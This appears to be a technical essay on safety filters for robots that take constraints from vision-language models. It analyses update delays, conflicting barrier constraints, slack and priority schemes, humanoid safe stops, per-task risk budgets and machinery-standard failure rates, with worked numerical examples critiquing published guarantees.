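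Average times are also too optimistic for a guarantee. The grounding time varies with the number of rules, and its standard deviation of 1.14 seconds is larger than its mean. If the three times vary independently, a total two standard deviations above the average is about 7.6 seconds. At 1 m/s the robot then needs 8.6 m, which exceeds the usable range even when the first image is right.

The way the map combines evidence can cause a further delay. Suppose the VLM misses a danger in one image and finds it in the next, and each image adds the same number of points to a floor cell. Half of the cell's observations are then safe, so CORE keeps counting the cell as safe until at least a third image. If a danger appears on floor that the VLM has already judged safe in five images, the software needs six more images, which take about 26 seconds. The delay may be shorter in practice because images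 taken from nearby put more points in each cell.

When the rule arrives, it can also change the command abruptly. At 1 m/s, a robot that photographed a danger 7 m away is 1.84 m from it when the update takes effect. With α(h) = 0.25h, the permitted speed at that distance is 0.46 m/s, so the filter cuts the commanded speed by more than half in one step. CORE's equations assume that the robot follows such a command immediately, but a robot that brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs about a second. During that time it moves faster than the filter allows, so the model premise fails too.

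Moving hazards are much harder to handle. Suppose a person walks at 1.2 m/s towards a robot that is moving at 0.5 m/s. The robot needs 5.16 seconds to react and one second to stop. In that time the person covers 7.4 m and the robot covers 2.8 m, so the required distance is more than 10 m. CORE's semantic loop is too slow for this case, so a faster geometric check has to protect the person.

### Unseen ground and speed limits

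One remedy is to treat every place as unsafe until the system has classified it as safe. If a classification arrives late, the robot then stops at the edge of the known area instead of driving into an unknown danger. CORE classifies a floor cell by its share of safe observations. That share is undefined for a cell with no observations, so the engineer has to decide separately how to treat unseen ground.

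The rule limits the robot's speed. Just before a new answer takes effect, the most recent map comes from an image that is 9.53 seconds old. If that image showed safe ground up to 7 m ahead, a robot moving at v has 7 − 9.53v metres of it left. To stop within that distance, it can go no faster than about 0.69 m/s. With CORE's choice of α, the filter begins to slow the robot at about 0.52 m/s.

The robot also cannot see the ground within 3 m, so under a strict version of the rule it could not take its first step. Someone has to declare the starting area safe. Ravichandran and colleagues similarly assume a starting safe radius of 4 m when they calculate their probabilistic guarantee.

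The safe set would shrink again if the software let old observations expire to allow for people and objects that move. At 0.35 m/s, the robot last measured the ground in front of its feet at least 8.6 seconds ago, so a shorter expiry time would put its own position outside the safe set while it drove in a straight line. The rule also doesn't protect against wrong answers. When CORE overlooked the wet floor sign, the camera had already seen the floor around it.

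A robot can also adjust its speed to how far it can see. Ravichandran and colleagues do this by counting the images that the VLM can process before the robot covers a given distance. For 4 m at a top speed of 0.35 m/s and a delay of about 3 seconds, they count three images. Using a cautious detection rate of 75% per image, they calculate that at least 90% of journeys will be safe.

The 3-second delay is shorter than the 4.37 seconds measured for the VLM alone. With the measured delay, there is time for only two complete images. If errors are independent across images, the chance of missing a danger in every image rises from 1.6% to 6.3%.

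A faster model can be the safer choice even if it makes more mistakes. Gemma 3 12B got only 67% of the unsafe predicates right, compared with 85% for the 27B version, but it took 2.2 seconds instead of 4.1. Over the same 4 m, the small model can judge five images and the large one two. If errors are independent, the small model would miss the danger in all its images 0.4% of the time and the large one 2.3% of the time. If a model makes the same mistake in every image, the figures are 33% and 15%, and the large model is safer. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a danger that is hard to detect in one image is likely to be hard to detect in the next, and they leave the choice between speed and accuracy to later work.

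*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses visibility and road friction to set the minimum gap between a simulated car and the car in front. Every two seconds, a VLM reports the road surface, weather, time of day and street lighting. The software converts the surface into a friction value and the other three into a visibility score, and the minimum gap grows as either value falls. The controller runs 20 times a second and has to keep at least that gap. In 54 runs in which the car in front braked hard to a stop, the system succeeded every time. An otherwise identical controller that always assumed dry roads and clear weather succeeded in 81.5% of runs overall and in only half of those on snow.

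Each test kept the road, weather and light constant, so the results do not show what happens when the VLM detects a change. The required gap can then jump. At 72 km/h, the braking distance is about 51 m with wet-road friction and 102 m with snow friction. A car that follows at a safe distance for a wet road may be far too close as soon as the VLM detects snow. The VLM must detect the snow well before the car reaches it, or the gap must already be large enough. The visibility score is also estimated from the labels for weather, time of day and street lighting, rather than measured as the distance at which the camera can detect another car.

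### Margins that widen as a verdict ages

A filter can also account for the age of the model's answer. Suppose a robot arm must stay 10 cm from objects and 50 cm from a person's hand, and the VLM has just classified something on the table as a box. If the filter keeps a 10 cm margin until the next answer arrives, the arm may be 10 cm away when a hand reaches in. If the filter always keeps a 50 cm margin, the arm may be unable to do its task. A compromise is to start at 10 cm and widen the margin until the next answer arrives.

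The margin then changes gradually, so the time-varying barrier condition applies. If the margin widens at speed w, an arm at the boundary has to retreat at least that fast. The guarantee fails if the arm is too slow or something blocks its way.

How fast the margin should grow depends on how fast a hand could arrive. At 1 m/s, a hand covers 40 cm in 0.4 seconds, so the margin has to grow from 10 cm to 50 cm in that time. If the model takes more than 0.4 seconds to answer, the arm could never come closer than 50 cm. Growing the margin more slowly leaves the arm more room to work, but it requires assuming that no hand arrives in the interval, and the theorem does not cover that assumption.

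The software must also measure an answer's age from the moment the camera took the image. If it starts counting when the answer arrives, an answer that took five seconds counts as new. The method also cannot help with a hazard that the perception system has not yet located, because it needs an object to put the margin around.

### Letting the slow model change only the speed

If the VLM does not determine the safe set, its answers cannot make the set jump. *Dynamic Control Barrier Function Regulation with Vision-Language Models* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) uses the VLM only to adjust α, so a late answer or a sudden change in α cannot put the robot outside the set, though it can still let the robot approach an obstacle too fast.

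The controller runs 60 times a second and sends an image to the VLM every half second, without waiting for the answer. Compressing the model and shortening its output cut the average answer time from 1.482 to 0.695 seconds. An upper limit on α, based on the robot's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle, prevents the VLM from making the filter too permissive. If no new answer arrives within a set time, the controller ignores the last one and uses a stricter version of this limit.

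Chen and Chandra tested the system in four scenarios, each in two simulated environments. The robot reached its goal without a collision in all eight combinations. When they removed the upper limit, it collided in two. With α fixed at its largest value, it collided in six. With α fixed at its smallest value, it had no collisions, but its paths were 3.2 m longer on average and it once failed to reach the goal. Removing the upper limit changes more than how the system treats old answers, so the comparison does not show how much the check for old answers contributed.

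That check also measures an answer's age from when it arrived, so it does not count the time the VLM took to produce it. At the robot's top speed of 0.5 m/s, an answer that has just arrived describes the scene as seen from about 35 cm behind the robot's current position.

The filter's constraint has no term for obstacle motion, but two of the four scenarios included moving obstacles, so the theorem does not strictly apply to those runs. In one of them, the robot passed an approaching obstacle with 11 cm to spare.

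The method also depends on a correct h from another source. In the simulation, the filter used the centre and radius of each obstacle. A depth camera can supply similar data for a forklift or a traffic cone, but a wet floor has the same shape as a dry one. Unless something else marks the wet area as forbidden, the filter has no h for it, and changing α has no effect.

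## What happens when the perceived constraints cannot all be met?

When a perception system reports several hazards, the filter adds a barrier condition for each one to its quadratic program. Even if each h is a valid CBF, meaning that some command always satisfies its condition, there may be no command that satisfies all the conditions together. In that case, the program has no solution and the invariance theorem no longer applies.

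Control theorists call constraints compatible at a state if a single command can satisfy them all. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives an exact test for one quadratic barrier function with unlimited actuators. It includes the caveat that several functions may each pass the test even when no command satisfies all their constraints at once.

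### A robot between a person and a stove

Suppose a robot moves along a line, and the command u is its velocity. A person stands at 0 and a hot stove is at 0.8 m. The perception system has supplied two rules, to stay 0.5 m from the person and 0.5 m from the stove. For a robot at position p between them,

h₁ = p − 0.5 and h₂ = 0.3 − p

With α(h) = 2h, the person's condition is u ≥ 1 − 2p and the stove's is u ≤ 0.6 − 2p. Each condition is easy to meet alone, but the lower limit is 0.4 m/s above the upper one at every position, so no command satisfies both.

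*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) uses a general test for whether constraints can all be met. Each constraint has the form c + d·u ≥ 0. The constraints are compatible exactly when no sum of them, with non-negative weights that cancel u, leaves a negative constant. Here equal weights cancel u, and the constants sum to (2p − 1) + (0.6 − 2p) = −0.4, so the constraints cannot all be met.

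If the stove is at 1.2 m instead, h₂ becomes 0.7 − p and the sum becomes +0.4. The conflict disappears, and the robot can stand anywhere between 0.5 m and 0.7 m. Cohen and colleagues prove that a lower and an upper limit on the same quantity are compatible whenever the lower limit is less than the upper one. The result also holds for several quantities if the commands can control each independently, but it does not account for actuator limits.

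The proof also uses the same α for both limits in a pair. Suppose the person's condition used 4h and the stove's used h. With the stove at 1.2 m, a robot at 0.3 m would have to move away from the person at 0.8 m/s or more, but could approach the stove at no more than 0.4 m/s. A language model that sets a level of caution for each object, as in the system of Brunke and colleagues, could create a conflict like this even where there is enough room.

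Room to move sideways does not always help either. With the stove back at 0.8 m and the robot free to move in any direction on the floor, there is still no solution exactly halfway between the two hazards, although permitted floor begins only 30 cm to the side. Each condition constrains only how fast the distance is changing at that instant, and moving sideways from the midpoint does not immediately increase either distance. At 10 cm to the side a solution exists, but it requires a speed of at least 0.72 m/s. At 20 cm, 0.24 m/s is enough.

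### How perception creates conflicts

If the stove really is at 0.8 m, the perception system is correct and the rules contradict each other in this room. A model that evaluates hazards one at a time will not detect the contradiction. The more accurate prompting method of Brunke and colleagues covers one pair of objects per prompt, so no step checks whether the robot can satisfy all the resulting constraints together.

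A misperceived obstacle can produce the same conflict. If the real stove is at 1.2 m and the perception system places it at 0.8 m, the filter receives the same numbers as before. Extra clearance for perception error can also close the gap. Even if the perception system correctly places the stove at 1.2 m, a margin of more than 10 cm on each hazard leaves the robot nowhere to stand.

In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) protect a whole robot arm and the object it holds with a filter that imposes constraints at sampled points on their surfaces. In one timing test, 679 points produced 1,358 constraints on seven joint speeds. Stray depth readings on or next to the arm can make the filter treat the arm itself as an obstacle, which leads to "infeasibility or self-evasion". The researchers therefore discard readings within a buffer around the arm's known surface, which they widen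 by 2 cm to allow for sensor error and movement. This is safe only if no real obstacle starts inside the buffer.

Actuator limits can make even one constraint impossible to meet. With the stove at 1.2 m, a robot at 0.3 m must back away from the person at a speed of at least 0.4 m/s. If its top speed is 0.3 m/s, the program has no solution. Moving hazards make this more likely, and Wilkinson and colleagues note that a fast obstacle can require joint speeds beyond the arm's limits even when the map is exact.

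### Is standing still always a solution?

Ravichandran and colleagues state that CORE's filter will always have a solution because the equations of motion are control-affine and zero is a valid command. Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, give conditions under which a claim like this is true. The robot must be inside every safe set (h ≥ 0), and the system must be driftless (f = 0), meaning that it does not move without a command. A zero command then satisfies every barrier condition, however many there are, as with the velocity-controlled cup. Being control-affine is not enough, because a control-affine system can have drift.

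In CORE's equations, velocity is the command, so the claim holds until a late update makes h negative. In the example with the stove at 0.8 m, at least one h is negative wherever the robot stands.

The claim also fails for a robot with momentum. Suppose the command is an acceleration, and the robot is 0.2 m from the boundary and approaching it at 0.8 m/s. A command of zero leaves the speed unchanged, so the robot crosses the boundary 0.25 s later. To stop in time, it must decelerate at 1.6 m/s² or more. If it can brake at only 0.5 m/s², no command keeps it in the set, although h is still positive. Ravichandran and colleagues leave cases where such dynamics matter, such as high-speed driving, to future work.

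CORE avoids conflicts between separate conditions by merging all rules into one map with a single h, the signed distance to the nearest edge of the safe region. The merged condition can be solvable but dangerous to follow. In a narrow corridor with the person at 0 and the stove at 0.8 m, the merged forbidden region runs from −0.5 m to 1.3 m. A robot at 0.41 m is slightly closer to the edge beyond the stove than to the edge beyond the person. With CORE's α(h) = 0.25h, the barrier condition would require it to drive toward the stove at 0.22 m/s. From 0.39 m, it would have to drive toward the person.

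### Breaking every rule a little

A common way to keep the program solvable is to add slack variables, which measure how far the command may violate each condition. The program then penalises the slack:

minimise (u − u_nom)² + β(δ₁² + δ₂²), subject to u ≥ 1 − 2p − δ₁ and u ≤ 0.6 − 2p + δ₂

δ₁ and δ₂ are non-negative, and β sets the size of the penalty. This program always has a solution. With a nominal command of zero and the stove at 0.8 m, the robot settles at 0.4 m, which is 0.1 m inside each forbidden zone, so neither zone's invariance guarantee holds.

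The weights determine how the robot divides the violation. If the person's slack is weighted nine times as heavily as the stove's, the robot settles at 0.48 m, 2 cm inside the person's zone and 18 cm inside the stove's. Perception errors can shift this balance. If the system lists one stove twice, as "stove" and "oven", and all the weights are equal, the robot settles at about 0.37 m, which is 13 cm inside the person's zone.

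Slack can weaken a rule even when the rules do not conflict. Suppose the stove is at 1.2 m and the robot's own controller commands 0.3 m/s towards the person. With β = 1, the robot settles at 0.35 m, which is 15 cm inside the person's zone, although it has room to obey both rules. With β = 100, the intrusion is 1.5 mm. An engineer who uses slack should also log its value, because the solver no longer fails when the rules conflict.

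Brunke and colleagues went further with their rule that a cup of water must stay upright, replacing strict limits on the cup's orientation with the rotation penalty described earlier. The penalty has two terms, one for the difference between the cup's orientation and its orientation at pick-up, and one for fast rotation.

For rotation about one axis, a cost like this lets the cup tilt until the penalty balances the command. The final angle grows in proportion to the commanded rotation speed, so a fast enough command can tip the cup. The 0.00% violation rate in the robot experiments covers the semantic regions, collisions and joint limits, but not this rule.

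### Ranking the rules or dropping some

A priority order keeps the most important constraint strict and relaxes the others. *Hierarchical Relaxation of Safety-critical Controllers* (2023) applied this idea to pairs of contradictory conditions on four-legged robots. *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Maithani, Arab and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a robot arm next to a person. A depth camera tracked the person's head and hand, and the filter had a slack variable for the hand constraint but not for the head constraint.

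Over 40 runs, the arm consistently moved away when the head approached. It also avoided a fast-moving hand, but a slow hand could touch it. The researchers consider this acceptable when slow movement means the person wants to work with the robot, but not when the robot holds a sharp tool. In a simulation with two obstacles, the arm hit the less important one when the researchers allowed too much slack.

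Their proof shows that the relaxed program has a solution whenever the original one does. The relaxation matters most when the original has no solution, and then the head's constraint must still be compatible with the joint speed limits. If the head moves towards the arm faster than the arm can retreat, the relaxed program has no solution either. The ranking also depends on correct labels, so if the perception system mistakes a hand for a glove, the hand gets the glove's priority.

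Dropping some constraints entirely is a cruder alternative to slack. Rousseas, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Feasibility Analysis and Constraint Selection in Optimization-Based Controllers* that slack may violate many rules slightly when the robot could have obeyed most of them in full. When the robot is caught between the person and the stove, slack breaks both rules, while dropping one would let it obey the other exactly. Finding the largest set of compatible constraints is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, so the researchers use approximate methods that run while the robot operates.

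*Algorithms for Finding Compatible Constraints in Receding-Horizon Control of Dynamical Systems* (2023) presents a method for choosing which constraints to drop based on their Lagrange multipliers, which measure how strongly each constraint affects the solution. The usual search for a largest compatible set uses slack variables, which are zero whenever the constraints are compatible and so give no warning of a conflict. Multipliers can be non-zero while the constraints are still compatible, and their values over a prediction horizon can indicate which constraints to drop.

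Keeping as many constraints as possible is not always the safest choice. If the perception system lists the stove twice, the largest compatible set keeps both stove constraints and drops the one for the person. Rousseas and colleagues avoid this by dividing constraints into hard ones, which the filter never drops, and soft ones. They assume that the hard constraints are always compatible.

An engineer can check this assumption in advance for constraints that do not change, such as joint limits and walls. *From Vertices to Convex Hulls* (Mousavi, Tan and Ames, 2026) gives conditions under which checking a few corner points proves compatibility for every state between them. The engineer cannot do this for a constraint that a vision-language model generates during operation. If the system treats that constraint as hard, the assumption may fail, and if it treats it as soft, the filter may not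 enforce it.

A dropped rule gives no protection. Suppose the filter drops the stove's rule while the controller commands 0.3 m/s towards the stove. From 0.5 m, the robot reaches the stove in one second. If the filter had kept the rule with slack and β = 1, the robot would have stayed at 0.5 m.

### Keeping an escape route

The responses so far deal with a conflict after it appears. A backup control barrier function prevents some conflicts by keeping the robot where a known manoeuvre still works. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a backup set, which is a small region known to be safe, and a backup controller, which respects the actuator limits and keeps the robot in that region once it is there. Software simulates the backup controller from the robot's current state over a fixed period. A state counts as safe if this simulated run breaks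 no constraint and ends in the backup set.

For the robot with momentum, the backup controller could be full braking and the backup set could be standing still in a permitted place. At 0.8 m/s with braking at 0.5 m/s², the robot needs 0.64 m to stop, so the filter has to intervene before the margin falls below this distance. The program always has a solution because the backup controller's command satisfies the constraints. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the guarantee to robots that have only an estimate of their state.

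Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, use a shorter prediction of one sampling period. Their software tries a finite set of accelerations and predicts whether the constraints will still be compatible at the end of that period. It uses the result to choose the nominal command, and the filter keeps all its constraints hard. This steers the robot away from conflicts it can still avoid one step ahead, but doesn't help if a conflict became unavoidable earlier.

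Both methods base their predictions on the constraints known at the time. If a new constraint forbids the place where the robot planned to stop, the escape route is no longer valid. With the stove at 0.8 m, the robot has no permitted place to stop, so no backup set exists either.

The table compares the responses for the stove at 0.8 m, with a nominal command of zero unless it gives another.

| Response | What the robot does | What remains guaranteed |
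|---|---|---|
| Equal slack | Settles at 0.4 m, 10 cm inside both zones | Neither zone |
| Priority for the person, slack for the stove | Settles at 0.5 m, 20 cm inside the stove's zone | The person's zone, if the motors can satisfy that condition |
| Dropping the stove's rule | May drive into the stove if the controller commands it | The person's zone, on the same condition |
| Backup controller | Has no backup set here; with the stove at 1.2 m, stays between the zones | With the stove at 1.2 m, both zones within the actuator limits, until the constraints change |
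| Stopping | Stays where it was | Neither zone; the robot only stops adding motion of its own |

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is the usual last resort when the solver fails, and it is often a good one for a slow arm that isn't holding anything. But if the robot is holding a cup of water and someone has pushed a laptop under it, stopping leaves the cup above the laptop. A stopped robot also cannot move out of the way of a person who is about to fall onto it.

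Stopping a walking robot can cause an accident. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens (2026) explain that machine-safety standards generally treat a machine without power as safe, but a humanoid that loses power while walking falls over. Its safe state is a balanced standstill, which depends on the software that controls its balance. The researchers call this the fail-passive gap.

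One work cell built for a Unitree G1 humanoid has a light curtain, an emergency stop and a certified safety controller. In a comparable Siemens emergency-stop system for ordinary machines, standard methods put the detection part at about one dangerous failure per billion hours and the decision part at about five. The last part of that system cuts the power with two switches, so engineers can rate it too. For the humanoid, the last part is the balance software, which runs on a computer without a safety rating. No comparable failure rate exists for that part, and adding a certified stop button does not provide one.

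A robot can instead estimate whether it is still able to stop. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trains a neural network to recognise the states from which a fixed stopping controller reliably reaches a stable posture. The robot is meant to stay in these states, much as a backup CBF would require, but their boundary is learned from data and not proven correct.

Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, address the case where the robot can no longer stop upright. Their system, Safe-Stop, uses learned estimates of the probability that a stop will succeed and of how close the robot is to falling. If both estimates are favourable over a short run of recent readings, the robot tries to stop. Otherwise it switches to a controlled fall, in which its joints only damp the motion.

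In simulation, the stopping controller succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from recorded human movements. Its success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s and dropped between 2 and 3 m/s. The combined check wrongly approved 3.89% of the stops that would have failed, and 99.78% of its approvals were correct. If both figures refer to the same starting states, the check approved only about 65% of the stops that would have succeeded, and the robot would have fallen unnecessarily in the rest.

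The estimates use only measurements of the robot's own body and joints, with no map of its surroundings, so the choice between stopping and falling does not depend on whether a person or a hot stove is close enough for the robot to fall on.

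## How should the remaining risk be divided between perception and control?

Wider margins, earlier updates and escape routes make harm less likely, but they don't rule it out. Residual risk is the probability of harm that remains after all protective measures. A risk budget sets a limit on the residual risk and gives each possible cause a share of that limit. For a filter with a learned safe set, the causes are failures of the containment, update, feasibility and model premises.

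### Adding risks and multiplying them

The robot can leave the true safe set only if at least one premise fails. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, which mathematicians call the union bound:

P(robot leaves the true safe set) ≤ P(containment fails) + P(update fails) + P(feasibility fails) + P(model fails)

The bound holds however the failures depend on each other, but every term must cover the same whole unit, such as one task. Bounds for single control steps add up quickly. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI risk, splits a total δ evenly over three components and T future steps, which gives each component δ/(3T) per step, and notes that this is simple but not necessarily efficient. With four premises and a one-minute task at 20 steps a second, an even split of a 1% budget allows each premise about two failures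 per million steps.

Some engineers multiply success rates instead, which assumes independent failures. For small risks in a chain, the two methods give nearly the same result. Failure rates of 0.4%, 0.4%, 0.1% and 0.1% add up to 1%, while multiplying the success rates gives a failure rate of 0.997%. The independence assumption matters far more when engineers multiply failure rates to show that two parts will not fail together. If two detectors each miss 1% of hazards, multiplication gives a joint miss rate of 0.01%, but the true rate is 1% if they miss the same hazards.

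Multiplying probabilities is exact even when the events are not independent, provided each factor is conditional on the ones before it. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues used this in *The missing link* (2021) to build a safety argument for perception in automated driving. They give each dangerous pattern of perception errors a share of the risk budget, calculated by multiplying how often the traffic situation occurs, how often perception makes the error in that situation, and how often a crash follows. Another share covers patterns that nobody has listed. For cars, they suggest basing this share on an American catalogue of scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, but household robots have no accident record of that size.

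Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, assumed that perception errors and dangerous traffic situations are independent. In recordings from German motorways, cars spent about 20% of the time in situations where missing another vehicle could cause a crash. Under the independence assumption, the detector can therefore make at most five severe misses per million hours if severe collisions are to stay at or below one per million hours. The assumption is risky because rain, for example, can make other cars harder to see just when the road is slippery.

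### CORE's guarantee for a whole journey

The theorem behind CORE, the mobile-robot system of Ravichandran and colleagues, limits the probability that the robot ever enters a dangerous region that its perception has missed. It uses three quantities:

- The detection function m(r) is a cautious estimate of the probability that one new image reveals a dangerous region at distance r.
- The share γ is the fraction of scenes in which perception is hopeless, for example because the VLM never recognises a certain sign. The estimate m(r) need not hold there.
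- The danger score is D = c/(r + ℓ), where r is now the distance to the nearest undetected dangerous region, and c and ℓ are positive constants. D is small when the region is far away and reaches c/ℓ when the robot enters it.

If the robot takes enough images, or drives slowly enough, to keep the expected value of D at or below c(δ − γ)/ℓ, then by the theorem the probability of ever entering an undetected dangerous region is at most δ.

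The proof treats D as a supermartingale. This is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never higher than its present value, like the money of a gambler whose games are never favourable. Ville's inequality, which *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) gives in its general form, limits how high such a quantity can climb:

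P(Xₙ ≥ a for some n) ≤ E[X₀]/a, for any supermartingale X that is never negative

If a = c/ℓ and the starting expectation is at most c(δ − γ)/ℓ, the right side is at most δ − γ. Adding γ for the hopeless scenes gives a total of at most δ by the union bound.

### The gap between each moment and all moments

The theorem's stated condition limits the expected value of D at each time. By itself, this shows only that the robot is unlikely to be in a dangerous region at any one moment chosen in advance. The chance that it enters one at some point can be much higher.

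Suppose a journey has ten stretches with one new hazard each, and the robot has a 10% chance of driving into each hazard undetected, independently of the others. D is c/ℓ in a stretch where this happens and close to zero otherwise, so its expected value is about 0.1·c/ℓ in every stretch. With δ − γ = 0.1, the condition holds to a close approximation. But over the whole journey, the robot has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of entering at least one hazard.

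Ville's inequality does not apply here because D is not a supermartingale. After a safe stretch D is near zero, and its expected value rises again when the next hazard comes into range. The inequality would apply if we also assumed that the expected next value of D, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds its current value. For this to hold, new images must remove at least as much risk as the robot's movement and any new hazards add.

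Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they do not necessarily guarantee this when D is already low. They argue that the process is then an e-process, a more general process that also satisfies Ville's inequality. But the expected value of an e-process must stay below its limit even at moments that depend on the run, such as when the robot first enters a dangerous region. D is always c/ℓ at that moment, so the ten-stretch example is not an e-process either.

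The calculation behind CORE's certificate covers a single approach, in which the robot drives straight at a hazard 4 m away at top speed, so the result is best read as a limit on the risk of one encounter. An engineer could extend it to a journey by limiting the number of new hazards and dividing the risk among them. For example, a total risk of 10% split evenly over ten hazards would allow 1% for each.

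Earlier work on barrier functions under random disturbances follows this more cautious approach. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) constructs a process from h, checks that it is a supermartingale, and only then applies Ville's inequality, for a fixed number of steps. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) shows that the resulting bound on risk rises towards 1 as the number of steps grows. A bound that stays constant over an unlimited number of steps needs a reason why risk stops accumulating.

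### What 100 images can support

The 90% certificate of Ravichandran and colleagues corresponds to δ = 0.1. In the main text they assign one third of δ to γ, which allows for hopeless perception in 3.3% of scenes and leaves 6.7% for the rest. The appendix instead solves the problem with γ = 0, an assumption they describe as not conservative. They add that the guarantee would fall to 75% if all the errors occurred in the same 25% of scenes.

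The 25% comes from a cautious detection rate of 75% per image, derived from the VLM's score of 85 out of 100. If the images were independent, the true detection rate would be at least 75% with about 99% confidence. But testing on separate images measures how often the model is wrong, not whether it will be wrong again in the next image of the same hazard. Supporting γ = 3.3% at 95% confidence would take 89 different hazardous scenes with no persistent failures, and the simulated trials had six unsafe tasks.

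The test also measured only part of what m(r) has to cover. It scored the VLM's predicates but not grounding, the step where the software puts them in the right place, and grounding failures were the main problem in the laboratory.

Another problem is that the calculation places the three images at 4 m, 2.7 m and 1.3 m from the hazard, but CORE discards measurements closer than 3 m, so only the first would count. Starting at 7 m could repair the argument, because the usable band from 7 m to 3 m is also 4 m long, but the hazard would then have to be in plain view from 7 m.

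The images came from the researchers' own experimental settings, and a detection rate measured in a simulated hospital is weak evidence of the rate in a workshop. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) argues that test-set accuracy is only one input to an estimate of perception errors in use, along with how well the test scenes cover the intended surroundings, how much human labellers disagree, and whether the sensors and scenes in operation match those in development.

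Ravichandran and colleagues compare the certificate with the trials, in which CORE prevented 28 of 30 unsafe tasks (93%). The exact 95% confidence interval is 78% to 99%, so the result is consistent with a true rate of either 80% or 90%. In the laboratory, CORE prevented 13 of 15, with an interval of 60% to 98%.

### Errors that last

Even these intervals are too narrow if repeats of the same task tend to fail together. The 30 simulated trials were five repeats of six tasks. By a standard formula, n results with a correlation of ρ count as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, five repeats count as about 1.7 independent trials, and all 30 trials count as ten.

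Whether errors persist depends on their cause. In an example from Salay and colleagues, a car misjudges an oncoming vehicle's speed because of errors in successive camera frames. They treat each frame as independent if rain causes the errors, but if the vehicle's reflective paint causes them, the problem is present in every frame. The same per-frame error rate can mean very different risks, so they calculate the risk separately for each condition.

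Oboril and colleagues count every frame as a new situation. They point out that one 500-frame miss and 100 five-frame misses both give an error rate of 0.5 over 1,000 frames, although the practical difference is large. In their own data, an older academic lidar detector had three severe misses in 1.4 hours, totaling 17 frames. Counting frames gives one severe collision every 0.4 hours, while counting misses gives one every 2.3 hours.

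A missed detection matters for a moving vehicle if it lasts until it is too late to brake. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) tested this with a simulated car that followed another. Raising the detection frequency above about 75% prevented no further collisions. The longest gap between detections had a much greater effect. Perception tests should therefore follow each hazard through a whole approach and record the longest gap.

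### A budget of 1% per task

Suppose the owner of a household robot accepts a 1% chance per task that the robot leaves the true safe set. One possible division gives 0.4% to missing rules, 0.4% to misplaced boundaries, 0.1% to late updates and 0.1% to control failures, including infeasible constraints and errors in the motion model.

The shares of risk assigned to perception and control each need test evidence. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When this chance is below 5%, a tester who sees no failures in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below p. For p = 0.4%, this takes 748 trials without a failure.

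| Cause | Share per task | What a trial consists of | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | 0.4% | A new scene, with a list of dangers that other people wrote | 748 |
| Wrong boundary | 0.4% | A new scene, with measured positions of the hazards | 748 |
| Late update | 0.1% | A run with a hazard that appears at an unpredictable time | 2,995 |
| Control | 0.1% | A run on the robot with a correct safe set | 2,995 |

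One failure in the missing-rule trials would raise the number needed to almost 1,200. Together, the four results also hold with only 80% confidence, since each may be wrong 5% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence in all four together takes about 1,100 trials for each of the larger shares and 4,400 for each of the smaller ones. A test of the whole system against the 1% total takes only 299 failure-free tasks, but it does not show which part needs work, and testers must repeat it whenever any part changes.

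Existing results fall well short of these targets. CORE's filter had no enforcement failures in 90 trials, which supports an upper bound of about 3.3% on its failure rate, not 0.1%. Brunke and colleagues' better prompting method missed about 1% of the constraints on their list, which exceeds the 0.4% share if each task depends on one such constraint.

Fewer trials are enough if hazards are rare. If only one task in ten involves a danger that the VLM must recognise, the VLM can be allowed to miss 4% of those dangers, and 74 hazardous scenes without a failure are enough to support that limit. The tester then also needs evidence that only one task in ten involves such a danger.

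A 1% risk per task also adds up. At 100 tasks a day, the robot leaves the true safe set once a day on average, and at least once on 63% of days. Many of these events would be harmless, such as a cup passing 9 cm from a laptop instead of 10 cm. The owner has to decide whether the rest are acceptable.

### What machinery standards ask for

Safety standards for machines limit the rate of dangerous failures per hour of operation. ISO 13849-1 assigns each safety function, such as an emergency stop, a performance level (PL) from a to e. *PL (Performance Level)*, a guide from the sensor manufacturer Keyence, lists the rates in the standard's 2006 edition. IEC 62061, a parallel standard, uses safety integrity levels (SIL). The last column of the table converts each hourly upper limit to the equivalent for a five-minute task.

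| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding SIL | Upper limit per five-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | 1 in 120,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 1 in 4 million |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 1 in 12 million |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 1 in 120 million |

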